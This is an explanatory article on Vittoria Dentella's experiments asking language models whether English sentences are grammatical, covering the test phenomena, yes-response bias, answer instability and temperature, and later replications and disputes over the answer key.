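# Vittoria Dentella's tests of language models' grammaticality judgments

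## Grammaticality judgments and the claim Dentella set out to test

Vittoria Dentella is a linguist who compares the language abilities of AI systems with those of people. Dentella led *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) from the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona. The researchers asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical, and concluded from the poor answers that the models lacked humanlike command of language. Dentella has since moved to the University of Pavia and to related questions, including how ChatGPT's prose differs from human writing, the subject of *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

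The 2023 study borrowed its method from linguistics. A grammaticality judgment is an answer to the question of whether a given sentence is well formed in a language. Adult speakers of English accept "I ate an apple" and reject "I eated an apple", usually without stopping to think why. English forms most past tenses with "-ed", so a speaker who rejects "eated" has learned both the rule and that "eat" is an exception. Asking speakers to judge a sentence shows whether it breaks a rule. A recording of everyday speech could not show this, because a sentence may be missing from it simply because nobody happened to need it.

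Linguists have relied on grammaticality judgments for decades. Dentella and colleagues cite research in which people's judgments replicate well, and note that fieldworkers can get reliable judgments even from speakers of dying languages who have had little schooling. As a precaution, researchers usually ask people how they themselves use the language rather than what a teacher would call correct.

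Grammaticality is whether a sentence obeys the rules of the grammar, and the 2023 study treats it as a yes-or-no matter. Acceptability is how good the sentence sounds to a speaker, which also depends on memory, context and taste. Speakers may reject a grammatical sentence or accept an ungrammatical one, as *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion* (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, 2018) illustrates. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical (it means that the horse which someone raced past the barn fell), yet many readers find it unacceptable. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, since "key" takes "is", yet people sometimes accept it.

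The other distinction is between competence, meaning what a speaker or system knows of a language, and performance, meaning what it does on a given occasion. A tired participant who presses the wrong key has made a performance error but may still know the rule. A judgment is also performance, so a linguist has to infer competence from it. Much of the later argument about Dentella's study concerns how safe that inference is when a machine gives the judgment.

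### Language models as theories of language

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives each possible next word a probability. Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be words or parts of words. After "The cat sat on the", a model might give "mat" a probability of 20 percent, "floor" 10 percent and "of" almost nothing. During training, the program compares its prediction with the word that actually comes next in a text, then adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make that word slightly more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

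To produce text, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and starts again. To ask it a question, a user types the question and lets the program continue the text. If the text is "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" followed by a sentence, a likely continuation starts with "Yes" or "No". Developers give chat models extra training on human-written examples and human ratings, which makes a helpful answer the likely continuation. The choice of word usually involves some chance, so if "Yes" has a probability of 70 percent and "No" 30 percent, the model will output "No" about three times in ten tries.

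In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the Berkeley psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that the success of language models undermines "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language" that generative linguists have made. Noam Chomsky and the generative linguists who follow him hold that children could not work out a grammar from the speech around them without inborn principles specific to language. Language models start with no such principles, yet after training to predict text they produce long, coherent and grammatical prose.

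Piantadosi's first piece of evidence is a story ChatGPT wrote when asked how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier. The story had embedded clauses, correct pronouns and a plot, and a web search found no match for its opening line. Older programs that looked only at the previous few words could not have written it. Modern models have an attention mechanism, which lets a word far back in the text affect the next prediction, so the hero's name can return dozens of words after it last appeared. Piantadosi also cites studies of the models' inner workings, in which patterns of activity come to resemble the tree diagrams linguists draw for sentences.

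From there he argues that a language model is a scientific theory of language in its own right. The argument runs through an analogy. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance, r, or with distance squared. The physicist can write one equation that covers both options:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

and then find the value of α that best fits the measurements. A value near 1 favors the first theory and a value near 0 the second, so fitting a number amounts to choosing between theories. Training a language model is, on this view, the same procedure with billions of numbers and a vast space of possible grammars. The difference is that nobody wrote the candidates down beforehand, and it takes further research to read off which one won.

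Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and co-authors defended a narrower position in a 2023 preprint, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They distinguished formal competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from the ability to use language to reason and deal with the world. They thought the models had nearly mastered the rules and patterns, but were much more doubtful about their ability to use language in these ways. One can accept this and still reject Piantadosi's verdict on Chomsky, since a machine might learn the form of English in a way that no child does.

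Both positions imply that the models have learned the rules of English, and Dentella and colleagues set out to test this claim. Fluent output is incomplete evidence for it. A theory of English ought to both generate grammatical sentences and identify ungrammatical ones, and a program that mostly writes good sentences has shown only that it can do the first.

Dentella and colleagues reason that a person who has learned a rule applies it wherever it holds and notices when it is broken. Someone who knows the past tense of "eat" says "ate" and rejects "eated" every time. If a language model has learned the rule in the same sense, its judgments should be correct and should stay the same when a sentence is repeated. If its judgments are inaccurate or unstable, they see reason to doubt that the model has humanlike competence.

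People waver a little in their judgments because they get tired or distracted, or because they want to project a certain identity through the way they talk. Dentella and colleagues hold that none of this affects models, so a model's judgments should be at least as stable as a person's. For the same reason, they describe models' answers as informative only about grammaticality and reserve acceptability for humans.

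This last step is the weakest. Factors other than fatigue can make answers vary even when the knowledge is there. An obvious one is the chance involved in how a model picks words, which has no close human counterpart. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that a direct question tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knows the grammar, so a wrong answer could reflect ignorance of either. The inference is still a reasonable starting point, because linguists make it about people all the time, but the analogy with people is not enough to support it for a machine.

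### The eight phenomena

The test sentences covered eight points of English grammar, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. The examples below for plural attraction, intrusive resumption and adjective order are simple illustrations, not items from the test.

- Plural attraction: a verb must agree with its subject even when a different noun stands nearer, so "the key to the cabinets are" is wrong.
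- Anaphora: a word like "himself" or "themselves" must match the noun it refers back to.
- Center embedding: when one clause sits inside another, every subject still needs its own verb.
- Comparatives: "more ... than" must compare two things that one can count.
- Intrusive resumption: a pronoun may not fill the gap that a relative clause leaves open, as in "the book that I read it".
- Negative polarity items: words such as "ever" and "any" need a negation, or something like one, in the right place.
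- Order of adjectives: English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball".
- Order of adverbs: some sequences are out of order, such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the study's answer key marks as ungrammatical.

Center embedding is the hardest of these to see, so it helps to build a sentence up step by step. This one is a slightly shortened test item.

1. "The trophy was stolen." There is one subject and one verb.
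2. "The trophy that the athlete won was stolen." A clause about the trophy now separates "the trophy" from "was stolen".
3. "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired won was stolen." A clause about the athlete sits inside the clause about the trophy. The verbs pair off with the subjects from the inside out: the restaurant had hired, the athlete won, the trophy was stolen.
4. "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen." The word "won" has gone. Three subjects now share two verbs, and the athlete has nothing to do.

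Sentence 3 is grammatical and sentence 4 is not, though plenty of readers would guess the reverse. *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension* (Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues, 2010) describes a 1999 experiment by Gibson and Thomas in which English speakers rated sentences without the middle verb no worse than complete ones. Gibson and Thomas attributed this to memory. In their account, a reader who reaches "the restaurant" is waiting for three verbs, and also for the two empty slots in the relative clauses where "the trophy" and "the athlete" belong. Each of these expectations takes up one unit of memory for every new person or thing mentioned since it arose, except the main verb, which takes up none. The middle verb and its slot take up two units each, because the athlete and the restaurant have both been mentioned since. The innermost verb and its slot take up one each. The total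 of six is too much, so the reader drops the expectation of the middle verb, which uses the most memory, and then doesn't notice that the verb is missing.

Vasishth and colleagues found the same pattern in the reading behavior of English speakers, but German speakers had more trouble when the middle verb was missing. German puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, so its speakers have a lot of practice waiting for one. So memory limits alone cannot explain the English result, and habit seems to matter too.

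The anaphora items contain a different kind of distraction. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2024), a follow-up that reused four of the eight phenomena, gives a sample pair. The grammatical sentence begins "The police officer who aided the brilliant detectives reportedly disguised himself". The ungrammatical one begins "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves". Here "themselves" has to refer to the subject of "saved", which is the foreman, so the plural is wrong. The miners are plural, but they are the object of "supervised", not the subject of "saved".

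Human readers are good at ignoring the miners in sentences like this. Phillips, Wagers and Lau (2011), in *Grammatical Illusions and Selective Fallibility in Real-Time Language Comprehension*, report eye-tracking work on a similar sentence about a diva who accompanied some harpists. When the diva "presented themselves", rereading times depended on the mismatch with the diva, and the plural harpists made no difference. When the sentence had a verb that disagreed with the diva ("were flawless"), the harpists did interfere. People therefore seem to apply the anaphora rule well even where they slip on verb agreement. However, some speakers use "themselves" for a single person, an objection Hu and colleagues later raised against the answer key.

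Ungrammatical comparatives can sound natural. The classic example is "More people have been to Russia than I have", which most English speakers accept at first but then cannot explain. By contrast, "More people have been to Russia than elephants have" is odd but clear. It means that the number of people who have been there exceeds the number of elephants that have. Paraphrasing the first sentence the same way would require "the number of me", which makes no sense.

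Wellwood and colleagues tested four explanations with two rating studies and a recall task. In the first three, readers match each half of the sentence to a familiar template, repair the omitted words at the end, or take "more" to mean "others besides". The evidence favored the fourth, in which readers start by counting events. "People have been to Russia more than I have" makes sense, and a reader with this comparison in mind fails to notice that the actual wording does not allow it.

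A bad item in the follow-up reads, "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did." It has the same fault, since Sandra's sister is one person and the comparison needs a number of people. But a couple has a second child only once, so there are few repeated events to count. If Wellwood and colleagues are right, this sentence should fool fewer readers than the one about Russia.

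Negative polarity items such as "ever" need a negation in the right structural position. "No professor will ever say that" is grammatical, but "A professor will ever say that" is not, because it has no negation. "A professor that no student likes will ever say that" is also ungrammatical, even though it contains "no", because the negation is in the wrong position. Linguists call the required relation c-command. In a tree diagram of the sentence, "ever" must be somewhere below the first fork above the negative phrase. The first fork above "no professor" leads to the whole rest of the sentence, including "ever", while the first fork above "no student" leads only to "likes", inside the clause about the professor.

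Phillips and colleagues explain that the rule covers more than negation, since "ever" is also acceptable in questions and after "if". In 1979, William Ladusaw made the influential proposal that such words belong where a general statement implies a more specific one. For example, "John didn't buy a car" implies that he didn't buy a German car, but "John bought a car" doesn't imply that he bought a German one.

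A bad test sentence of this type begins "The lawyers that no businessmen respected have ever received criticism". It can sound fine to a reader who notices "no" before "ever" but loses track of its place in the sentence. But "no" applies to the businessmen, and the statement about the lawyers is positive. The good counterpart begins "No customers that the salesmen assisted have expressed any optimism", where "no" belongs to the main subject and so licenses "any".

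Several of these item types come from psychologists' and linguists' research on sentences that mislead human readers, but Dentella and colleagues said they chose the constructions because most appear regularly in what language models write and all can be judged without context. They also insisted that every bad sentence breaks a specific rule and that none counts as bad merely for being hard to follow. That makes the set a demanding test of whether a system follows the rules or goes by how a sentence sounds. It is less useful as a measure of everyday grammar. A hurried native speaker could also mistakenly answer "yes" to one of the bad sentences, so a model's score means little without human scores on the same sentences.

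## The 2023 experiment: asking three models whether sentences are grammatical

Dentella and colleagues ran their test between November 2022 and February 2023. They gave each of the three OpenAI models all 80 sentences ten times, in shuffled order, and collected 800 answers per model, or 2,400 in all.

The first model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on text that people wrote or rated highly. The researchers tested text-davinci-003 in January and ChatGPT in February. Both were trained further on human ratings, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers compared successive models from one company to see whether the later ones did better.

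The prompt was "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" followed by the sentence. The researchers kept all the interface's default settings and checked each "yes" or "no" response against their answer key.

For comparison, they recruited 80 native speakers of English through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Ten people judged each phenomenon, so each person saw ten sentences, ten times each. Participants also judged easy check sentences such as "Red is new door the", and the researchers excluded another 14 people who got any of these wrong. The median participant finished in just over nine minutes, or about five seconds a sentence.

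People and models saw the same question, but people answered by pressing C for correct or N for not correct, while the models could reply in any words. Hu and colleagues later criticized this difference. The models also got all eight kinds of sentence mixed together, whereas a participant who judged only center embeddings for nine minutes had a good chance to notice what the ungrammatical ones had in common.

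### Accuracy and the bias toward "yes"

Random guessing would score about 50 percent on this test. Text-davinci-002 scored 59.0 percent, text-davinci-003 55.6 percent and ChatGPT 57.0 percent, for an average of 57.2 percent. The average was reliably above chance, but the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

The paper also reports a logistic regression intercept of 0.585, which Dentella and colleagues incorrectly call an accuracy rate in a footnote. The intercept is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. Zero would mean even chances, and 0.585 corresponds to a 64 percent chance of a right answer on a typical sentence. The plain average is lower because the sentences varied a lot in difficulty, which pulls an average of percentages toward 50.

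A perfect judge would have answered "yes" half the time. Text-davinci-002 did so 60.0 percent of the time, ChatGPT 75 percent and text-davinci-003 89.1 percent. These shares, together with the accuracies, are enough to work out how each model treated good and bad sentences separately. Let H be the share of good sentences that got a "yes", and F the share of bad sentences that got one. Since the two kinds were equally common:

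accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

share of "yes" answers = (H + F) / 2

Adding the two equations gives H = accuracy + share of "yes" − 0.5. Subtracting the first from the second gives F = share of "yes" − accuracy + 0.5. For text-davinci-003, H is 0.556 + 0.891 − 0.5, or about 0.95, and F is 0.891 − 0.556 + 0.5, or about 0.84. The model therefore rejected only about 16 percent of the ungrammatical sentences. The last two columns below come from this calculation, and the others from the published figures.

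| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to good sentences (derived) | "Yes" to bad sentences (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75% | 82% | 68% |

Text-davinci-003 did very well on the grammatical sentences, but a program that answered "yes" to everything would score 100 percent on those. The gap between the last two columns is a better measure, because it would be zero for a program that ignored the sentence and 100 points for a perfect judge. The gaps for the three models were 18, 11 and 14 points, so they could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but only slightly.

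The table also suggests that text-davinci-003's extra training made it more likely to answer "yes" without making it better at distinguishing grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This is a guess based on one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

The models' accuracy varied widely between phenomena. Plural attraction was the only one where they beat chance on ungrammatical sentences. They accepted only about half of the grammatical sentences with center embedding, despite their general tendency to say "yes". Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models do well where a rule translates easily into which words tend to occur together, and badly where it depends on the structure of the sentence.

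The center embedding result fits this explanation, but plural attraction is harder to explain this way. In "the key to the cabinets are", the noun nearest the verb is plural, so a program that relied on neighboring words should accept the sentence. Dentella and colleagues suggest that a model could instead match the verb with whichever noun makes sense as its subject. That is possible, but the models may also have some grasp of structure, and five ungrammatical sentences per phenomenon are too few to tell which explanation is right.

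The human participants were not significantly better than the models at accepting grammatical sentences, but they rejected ungrammatical ones far more often. In their follow-up, Dentella and colleagues put human accuracy at only 76.1 percent on the four phenomena they reused. Some of the shortfall may come from disagreement about what counts as correct. One of the center embeddings in the test contains "the child who the lawnmower had startled", and the researchers concede that a strict reader would want "whom" and reject the sentence.

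### Why the answers kept changing

Dentella and colleagues presented each sentence ten times and measured instability in two ways. An oscillation is a change from one answer to the next, so a sentence can have at most nine. Deviation is the number of times out of ten that a model gave its less frequent answer, so it can be at most five. They illustrate the difference with four sequences, where Y is "yes" and N is "no".

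| Ten answers to one sentence | Oscillations | Deviations |
|---|---|---|
| YYYYYYYYYN | 1 | 1 |
| YYYYNYYYYY | 2 | 1 |
| YYYYYNNNNN | 1 | 5 |
| YNYNYNYNYN | 9 | 5 |

A single "no" in the middle of a run of "yes" answers counts as two oscillations, because the answer changes and then changes back, but only one deviation. A model that switched from "yes" to "no" halfway through and kept answering "no" would have one oscillation and five deviations.

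The researchers estimated an 18 to 26 percent chance that a model's answer would differ from its previous one. On average, a model gave its less frequent answer 1.84 times out of ten. Text-davinci-003 was the most consistent, though the researchers note that a strong bias toward one answer makes any model look consistent.

Text-davinci-002 was the least stable, especially on bad sentences, where its previous answer did not help predict its next. Its deviations on those sentences averaged an estimated 2.83 to 3.77. Because this is below the maximum of five, Dentella and colleagues concluded that the model still preferred one answer. But ten tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly five heads and five tails. The rarer side comes up 3.77 times on average, which is the top of the estimated range, so the model may have had hardly any preference on many of these sentences.

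Repetition did not help the models much. ChatGPT seemed to improve a little on the ungrammatical sentences, text-davinci-002 got worse overall, and text-davinci-003 improved on the grammatical sentences about as much as it declined on the ungrammatical ones. People and models did not differ significantly in consistency at first, but people became more consistent and more accurate with repetition, while none of the models became more consistent.

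Memory could explain some of that, because a person who judged the same sentence a minute ago may remember the answer. A model has no record of earlier questions if each one starts a new session, and the researchers don't make clear whether they asked the questions in the same session.

A larger problem is that the models draw their words at random. With "yes" at 0.7 and "no" at 0.3, two independent answers will differ if the first is "yes" and the second "no", or the other way round:

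0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

So the answer changes 42 percent of the time, even though the probabilities stay the same. A model that gave one answer seven times in eight would change its answer about 22 percent of the time, which is in the middle of the range Dentella and colleagues estimated.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, at a temperature of zero the program should always pick the most likely token. Temperatures between zero and one increase the lead of the likelier word. With only two options, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so odds of 7 to 3 in favor of "yes" become 49 to 9. The model would then answer "yes" about 84 percent of the time, and two answers would differ only 26 percent of the time.

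In *The Temperature Feature of ChatGPT*, Davis, Van Bulck and colleagues (2024) gave text-davinci-003, one of the models in Dentella's study, three short writing tasks, ten times each. At temperature zero, all ten responses to each task were identical. They saw some variation at zero in other models, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts because of how the computers grouped requests for processing.

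The phrase "default settings" doesn't identify the temperature used in the 2023 study. Davis and colleagues say the default is 1 for programs that connect directly to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI warns that its Playground, a web page for trying out models, may use different defaults.

Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, chose not to measure stability, partly for this reason. They argue that temperature determines how stable a model's answers are when each question is asked in a separate session. If the questions share a session, the model may treat a repeated question as a hint that its last answer was wrong, as a person might.

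Dentella and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They accept that the models may have randomness built in, but say that in a reliable model it would affect only the wording of an answer, not its truth. That is a fair standard for a tool, but it is less convincing as an argument about what the models have learned. A model draws "yes" or "no" in the same way as any other word, with no separate step that determines the facts before the wording is chosen.

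Frequent changes in a model's answers mean that it had only a weak preference. If it gave "no" a probability of 0.99 for every bad sentence, random drawing would rarely change its answer. We would expect a speaker who knows that "eated" is wrong to have a stronger preference. The researchers also treat the changes as a sign that the models were applying no consistent strategy, right or wrong, but this doesn't follow. A model could assess a sentence the same way every time, give "no" a probability of 0.7 each time, and still produce a mixture of answers.

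The researchers also removed most of the randomness by counting only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, which is close to what temperature zero would have produced. The share of "yes" answers rose from 74.7 to 85.0 percent. Text-davinci-003 accepted every grammatical sentence, and the models as a group did even worse on the ungrammatical ones. Chance can therefore explain much of the models' inconsistency but not their poor judgments, and it made their bias toward "yes" look smaller than it was.

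### From poor judgments to missing grammar

Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules of English grammar. Their main reason was that the models failed to reject ungrammatical sentences. To be what linguists call "observationally adequate", a grammar must separate the sentences of a language from other strings of words, which is about the least one can ask of a theory of a language. On this view, a model that accepts "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen" has not learned which strings of words are English sentences, however well it writes.

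Dentella and colleagues also thought the models had an unfair advantage over children. Parents seldom tell a child that a sentence is ungrammatical, and their corrections usually concern pronunciation or meaning. The models were trained with human feedback, which the researchers regard as rich information about what is wrong. They argue that if the models still accept ungrammatical sentences, the models must differ from people in some basic way.

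The argument depends on what the feedback contained. Ratings show which answers people preferred, and since the models mostly write grammatical English, raters probably had few chances to penalize a missing verb in a center embedding. In their follow-up, Dentella and colleagues support the point with ChatGPT's description of its training, but a model's account of its own training is not good evidence.

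Dentella and colleagues offered two explanations for the yes-response bias and called both speculative. The models might default to "yes" when the answer is unclear, or the bias might come from the training text, where grammatical sentences vastly outnumber ungrammatical ones. *Artificial Intelligence applications do not understand the limits of grammar like humans*, a public summary from ICREA, the Catalan research institution where Leivada holds a post, presents the first explanation as a finding.

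Reversing the question can help distinguish a bias toward the word "yes" from a bias toward accepting sentences. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, asked 53 models whether sentences in 30 languages had "any grammar or spelling issues", so that "yes" meant the sentence was bad. The models still tended to accept bad sentences. This counts against a simple bias toward "yes", at least in these newer models, though linguists had written the sentences to fool language models.

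Hu and colleagues object that the models may not have understood the question, and this objection applies to the whole experiment. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that the experiment requires a model to put its sensitivity to grammar into words. Dentella and colleagues replied that ChatGPT shows a warning when it cannot carry out a request, and that they saw none. This reply is weak, since a model can misinterpret a question and answer it anyway.

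Their better reply is that if every test that works for people can be dismissed as unsuitable for models, no result could ever count against the claim that models have humanlike language ability. This is a strong point against anyone who says that models understand language as people do, because that includes being able to answer a simple question about a sentence. It is weaker against Mahowald and Ivanova's narrower claim that models have learned the rules and patterns of a language. That claim can be tested in another way, such as by comparing the probabilities models assign to sentences, as long as its defenders say beforehand what result would prove them wrong.

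The study therefore supports the claim that these three models, asked this question at default settings, were poor at rejecting these ungrammatical sentences and worse at it than people. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) summarize their result in roughly these terms in *Reply to Hu et al*. The study gives much less support to the 2023 paper's broader claim that the models had learned neither the rules of grammar nor the meanings of words, and so could not serve as theories of human language. The broader claim also assumes that a model that had learned the rules would have used them to answer the question, and it fits poorly with the models' success on plural attraction.

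The paper ends with an even more general argument, taken from Chomsky. Whether a sentence is grammatical does not depend on whether it appears in a collection of texts or on how probable it is. Language models learn from exactly these things, so Dentella and colleagues say the models cannot master the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The experiment did not test this argument, which implies that larger models trained in the same way should keep failing. By the time the paper appeared in December 2023, the researchers had already tested GPT-4 on four of the eight phenomena.

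## Repeat tests with other prompts, newer models and human raters

In 2024, Hu and colleagues told models to answer C for correct or N for not correct instead of letting them reply freely. People in the 2023 experiment had received the same instruction. Hu and colleagues retested text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 and also tested two newer OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

The yes-response bias disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants, even when graded with Dentella's answer key.

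Text-davinci-003 is the most informative case, because it had answered "yes" 89.1 percent of the time in the original test. When it answered with letters instead of words, it lost that bias but could still hardly tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The form of the answer can therefore explain its bias but not its low accuracy. The result also counts against Dentella and colleagues' suggestion that the bias came from the mostly grammatical training text, because that should have made the model favor C as well.

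Yes/no questions affect models' answers on other topics too. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that putting questions in a yes/no format significantly influenced the answers in English, German and Polish. The effect can favor "no". In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight recent models about moral stories, using opposite wordings such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?" A model with no preference for either answer would give the same verdict both times. On average, the models gave a verdict 22 percentage points less often when it required answering "yes" than when it required answering "no" to the opposite question.

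That complicates the evidence from M-GATE, the test in which Burkert and colleagues asked whether a sentence had any grammar or spelling issues. A model that wrongly accepted a bad sentence was answering "no", so a general preference for "no" could have produced the same errors. The preference seen in moral verdicts may not carry over to grammaticality judgments. Still, researchers who want to measure a bias toward accepting sentences need to ask both whether a sentence is correct and whether it has errors.

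It is less clear why the newer models did so well. ChatGPT, from the same GPT-3.5 family as GPT-3.5 Turbo, had scored only 57.0 percent in February 2023. The new instruction or changes to the model could explain the improvement. Hu and colleagues do not report testing GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 with the original open question, which would have helped separate the two effects.

### Off-task answers and public test sentences

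Leivada and colleagues objected to how Hu and colleagues had coded the replies. One model had responded, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues counted this as correct, apparently because it ended in the right letter, though nobody would accept such an answer from a human participant. Hu and colleagues also left out about 4 percent of the davinci models' replies because they could not read them as either letter.

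The objection to the reply about Karen is fair, but the missing replies make little difference to the scores. If a model scored 50 percent on the remaining replies, counting the missing 4 percent as wrong would lower its score to 48. Hu and colleagues mention no missing replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, the models that beat people. Leivada and colleagues don't say which model wrote the sentence about Karen, or how many similar replies they found.

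A bigger concern is that the test may have been in newer models' training data. Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that their materials were already online when they tested GPT-4 in September 2023. The materials were also online when Hu and colleagues ran their test. A model whose training text included the sentences and their labels could give some right answers from memory.

In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) tested ChatGPT in the same month as Dentella's original test, but with different sentences. They used 2,355 sentences covering 148 contrasts from a 2013 survey by Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida. ChatGPT rated sentences in two experiments and chose the better sentence of a pair in a third. Overall, it agreed with linguists on 89 percent of the contrasts, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary speakers in the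 2013 survey.

These sentences had been public for a decade, so exposure is a possible problem here too. The scoring was also more lenient. In the rating experiments, ChatGPT counted as agreeing with linguists on a contrast if it rated the good sentences higher on average than the bad ones. A model that rated every sentence highly could still do well if it rated the good ones slightly higher. The 89 percent is therefore compatible with the 57 percent in Dentella's test, because ChatGPT may have been able to rank sentences without being able to reliably classify each one as grammatical or ungrammatical. Dentella's sentences also included several types that mislead human readers.

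### Disagreement over the answer key

The human participants in the 2023 study often disagreed with the answer key. Hu and colleagues calculated that people scored 47.1 percent on center embedding, slightly worse than guessing. People also accepted misordered adverbs, as in "Gary still perhaps drives to work", 43 percent of the time. On anaphora, one group followed the key and the other accepted all the sentences, including those in which "themselves" referred to one person.

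Dentella and colleagues attribute such answers to performance factors. In their follow-up, they list limited memory, distraction, fatigue and individual speech habits as reasons why people may not give the expected judgment. Hu and colleagues object that this view implies only the second anaphora group had performance problems. They find it more plausible that speakers differ in what they accept.

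For anaphora, Hu and colleagues have the better argument. Tired people make scattered mistakes, whereas someone who accepts every sentence of one kind is probably applying a rule. Listing individual speech habits as a performance factor is also odd. A speaker who regularly uses "themselves" for one person has a slightly different grammar from the answer key's, rather than failing to apply the same one. However, only ten people judged each phenomenon, so the split is weak evidence of how common this usage is.

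For center embedding, the performance explanation works better. If "won" is missing from the sentence about the trophy, "athlete" has no verb in any dialect, and Gibson and Thomas's memory account explains why readers fail to notice. Either explanation could account for the adverb sentences.

A model that judged center embeddings as people do would score about 47 percent, so one that scored 100 percent would be unlike people. Dentella and colleagues were asking whether models have humanlike competence, so they need a reason to excuse people's errors but not the models'. They argue that known features of human cognition explain people's errors, while there is no clear theory of models' abilities and limits. This is a good reason not to assume that a model knows a rule it fails to apply, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the rule.

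Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*, collected human ratings for seven other sentences that Dentella's group had used as examples in a later study. This is the published version of the paper by Goldberg and colleagues on puzzle statements. The examples in the earlier version include "The key to the drawers are on the table", which the key marks as ungrammatical, and "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which it marks as grammatical. (The second means that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs.)

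The researchers asked 120 people to rate the sentences from 1, completely ungrammatical, to 7, completely grammatical. The average ratings conflicted with the key on six of the seven. The researchers counted anything above 3.5 as grammatical, although the middle of the scale is 4, so a borderline sentence could have been misclassified. All the sentences were also of kinds known to confuse people. The result shows that the key is a poor guide to how people rate such sentences, but not that people and linguists disagree about English in general.

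Rakshit and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for ratings on the same scale. With a neutral prompt, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with people's, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. When the researchers told it to answer as a "usage-based" linguist, who treats language as a skill that people learn through communication, the correlation rose to 0.89. With only seven sentences, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so 0.60 is weak evidence of a relationship and 0.89 is stronger evidence.

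They also asked GPT-4o to answer as a generative syntactician, a linguist who studies the formal rules that produce sentences. They explained in the prompt that grammaticality has nothing to do with how plausible or easy to understand a sentence is, and asked for a one-word verdict. GPT-4o then agreed with the key on five of the seven, as did the newer GPT-5.1. The model had struggled to give the key's answers without this explanation, which supports Hu and colleagues' point that a wrong answer may come from misunderstanding the question.

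Dentella and colleagues doubt that trying several prompts makes the comparison fair. They say that people judge consistently however researchers present the task, whereas rewording a prompt can substantially change a model's answers. A model that needs "grammatical" explained is less dependable than a person who does not, but its success after the explanation is still evidence that it can apply the rules. The people in this study did not reproduce the answer key either.

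The seven sentences came from the introduction to a 2024 study led by Dentella. In that study, people answered 90 percent of comprehension questions about short statements correctly and beat every model. When Rakshit and colleagues repeated it, people scored 85.2 percent if they could reread the statements and 73.0 percent if they could not. Two newer models, o1-mini and GPT-5, answered every question correctly. The researchers consider the version without rereading closer to normal comprehension, but models can look back at the text, so 85.2 percent seems the fairer score to compare with theirs.

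### Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Dentella, Günther and Leivada published their own test of newer models in the journal PLOS ONE on July 17, 2025, after an earlier version in 2024. They had tested Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4 in September 2023, and compared the models' answers with those they already had from people and from the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, which they call ChatGPT-3.5.

They kept the original question but used only 40 sentences, covering anaphora, center embedding, comparatives and negative polarity items. They chose these four because the earlier models had done poorly on them. Each model judged every sentence ten times, for 1,200 answers in all. Bard and ChatGPT-3.5 performed about equally well, and GPT-4 did much better than both.

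| Measure | GPT-4 | People | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.3% | 76.1% | Yes |
| Chance that an answer differs from the previous one | 12.5% | 9.6% | Yes |
| Deviations per sentence | 1.03 | 0.81 | No |

GPT-4's lead over people came entirely from the grammatical sentences, of which it accepted 93.5 percent. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical and its overall accuracy was 80.3 percent, so it must have been right about roughly 67 percent of the ungrammatical ones, on which people did better.

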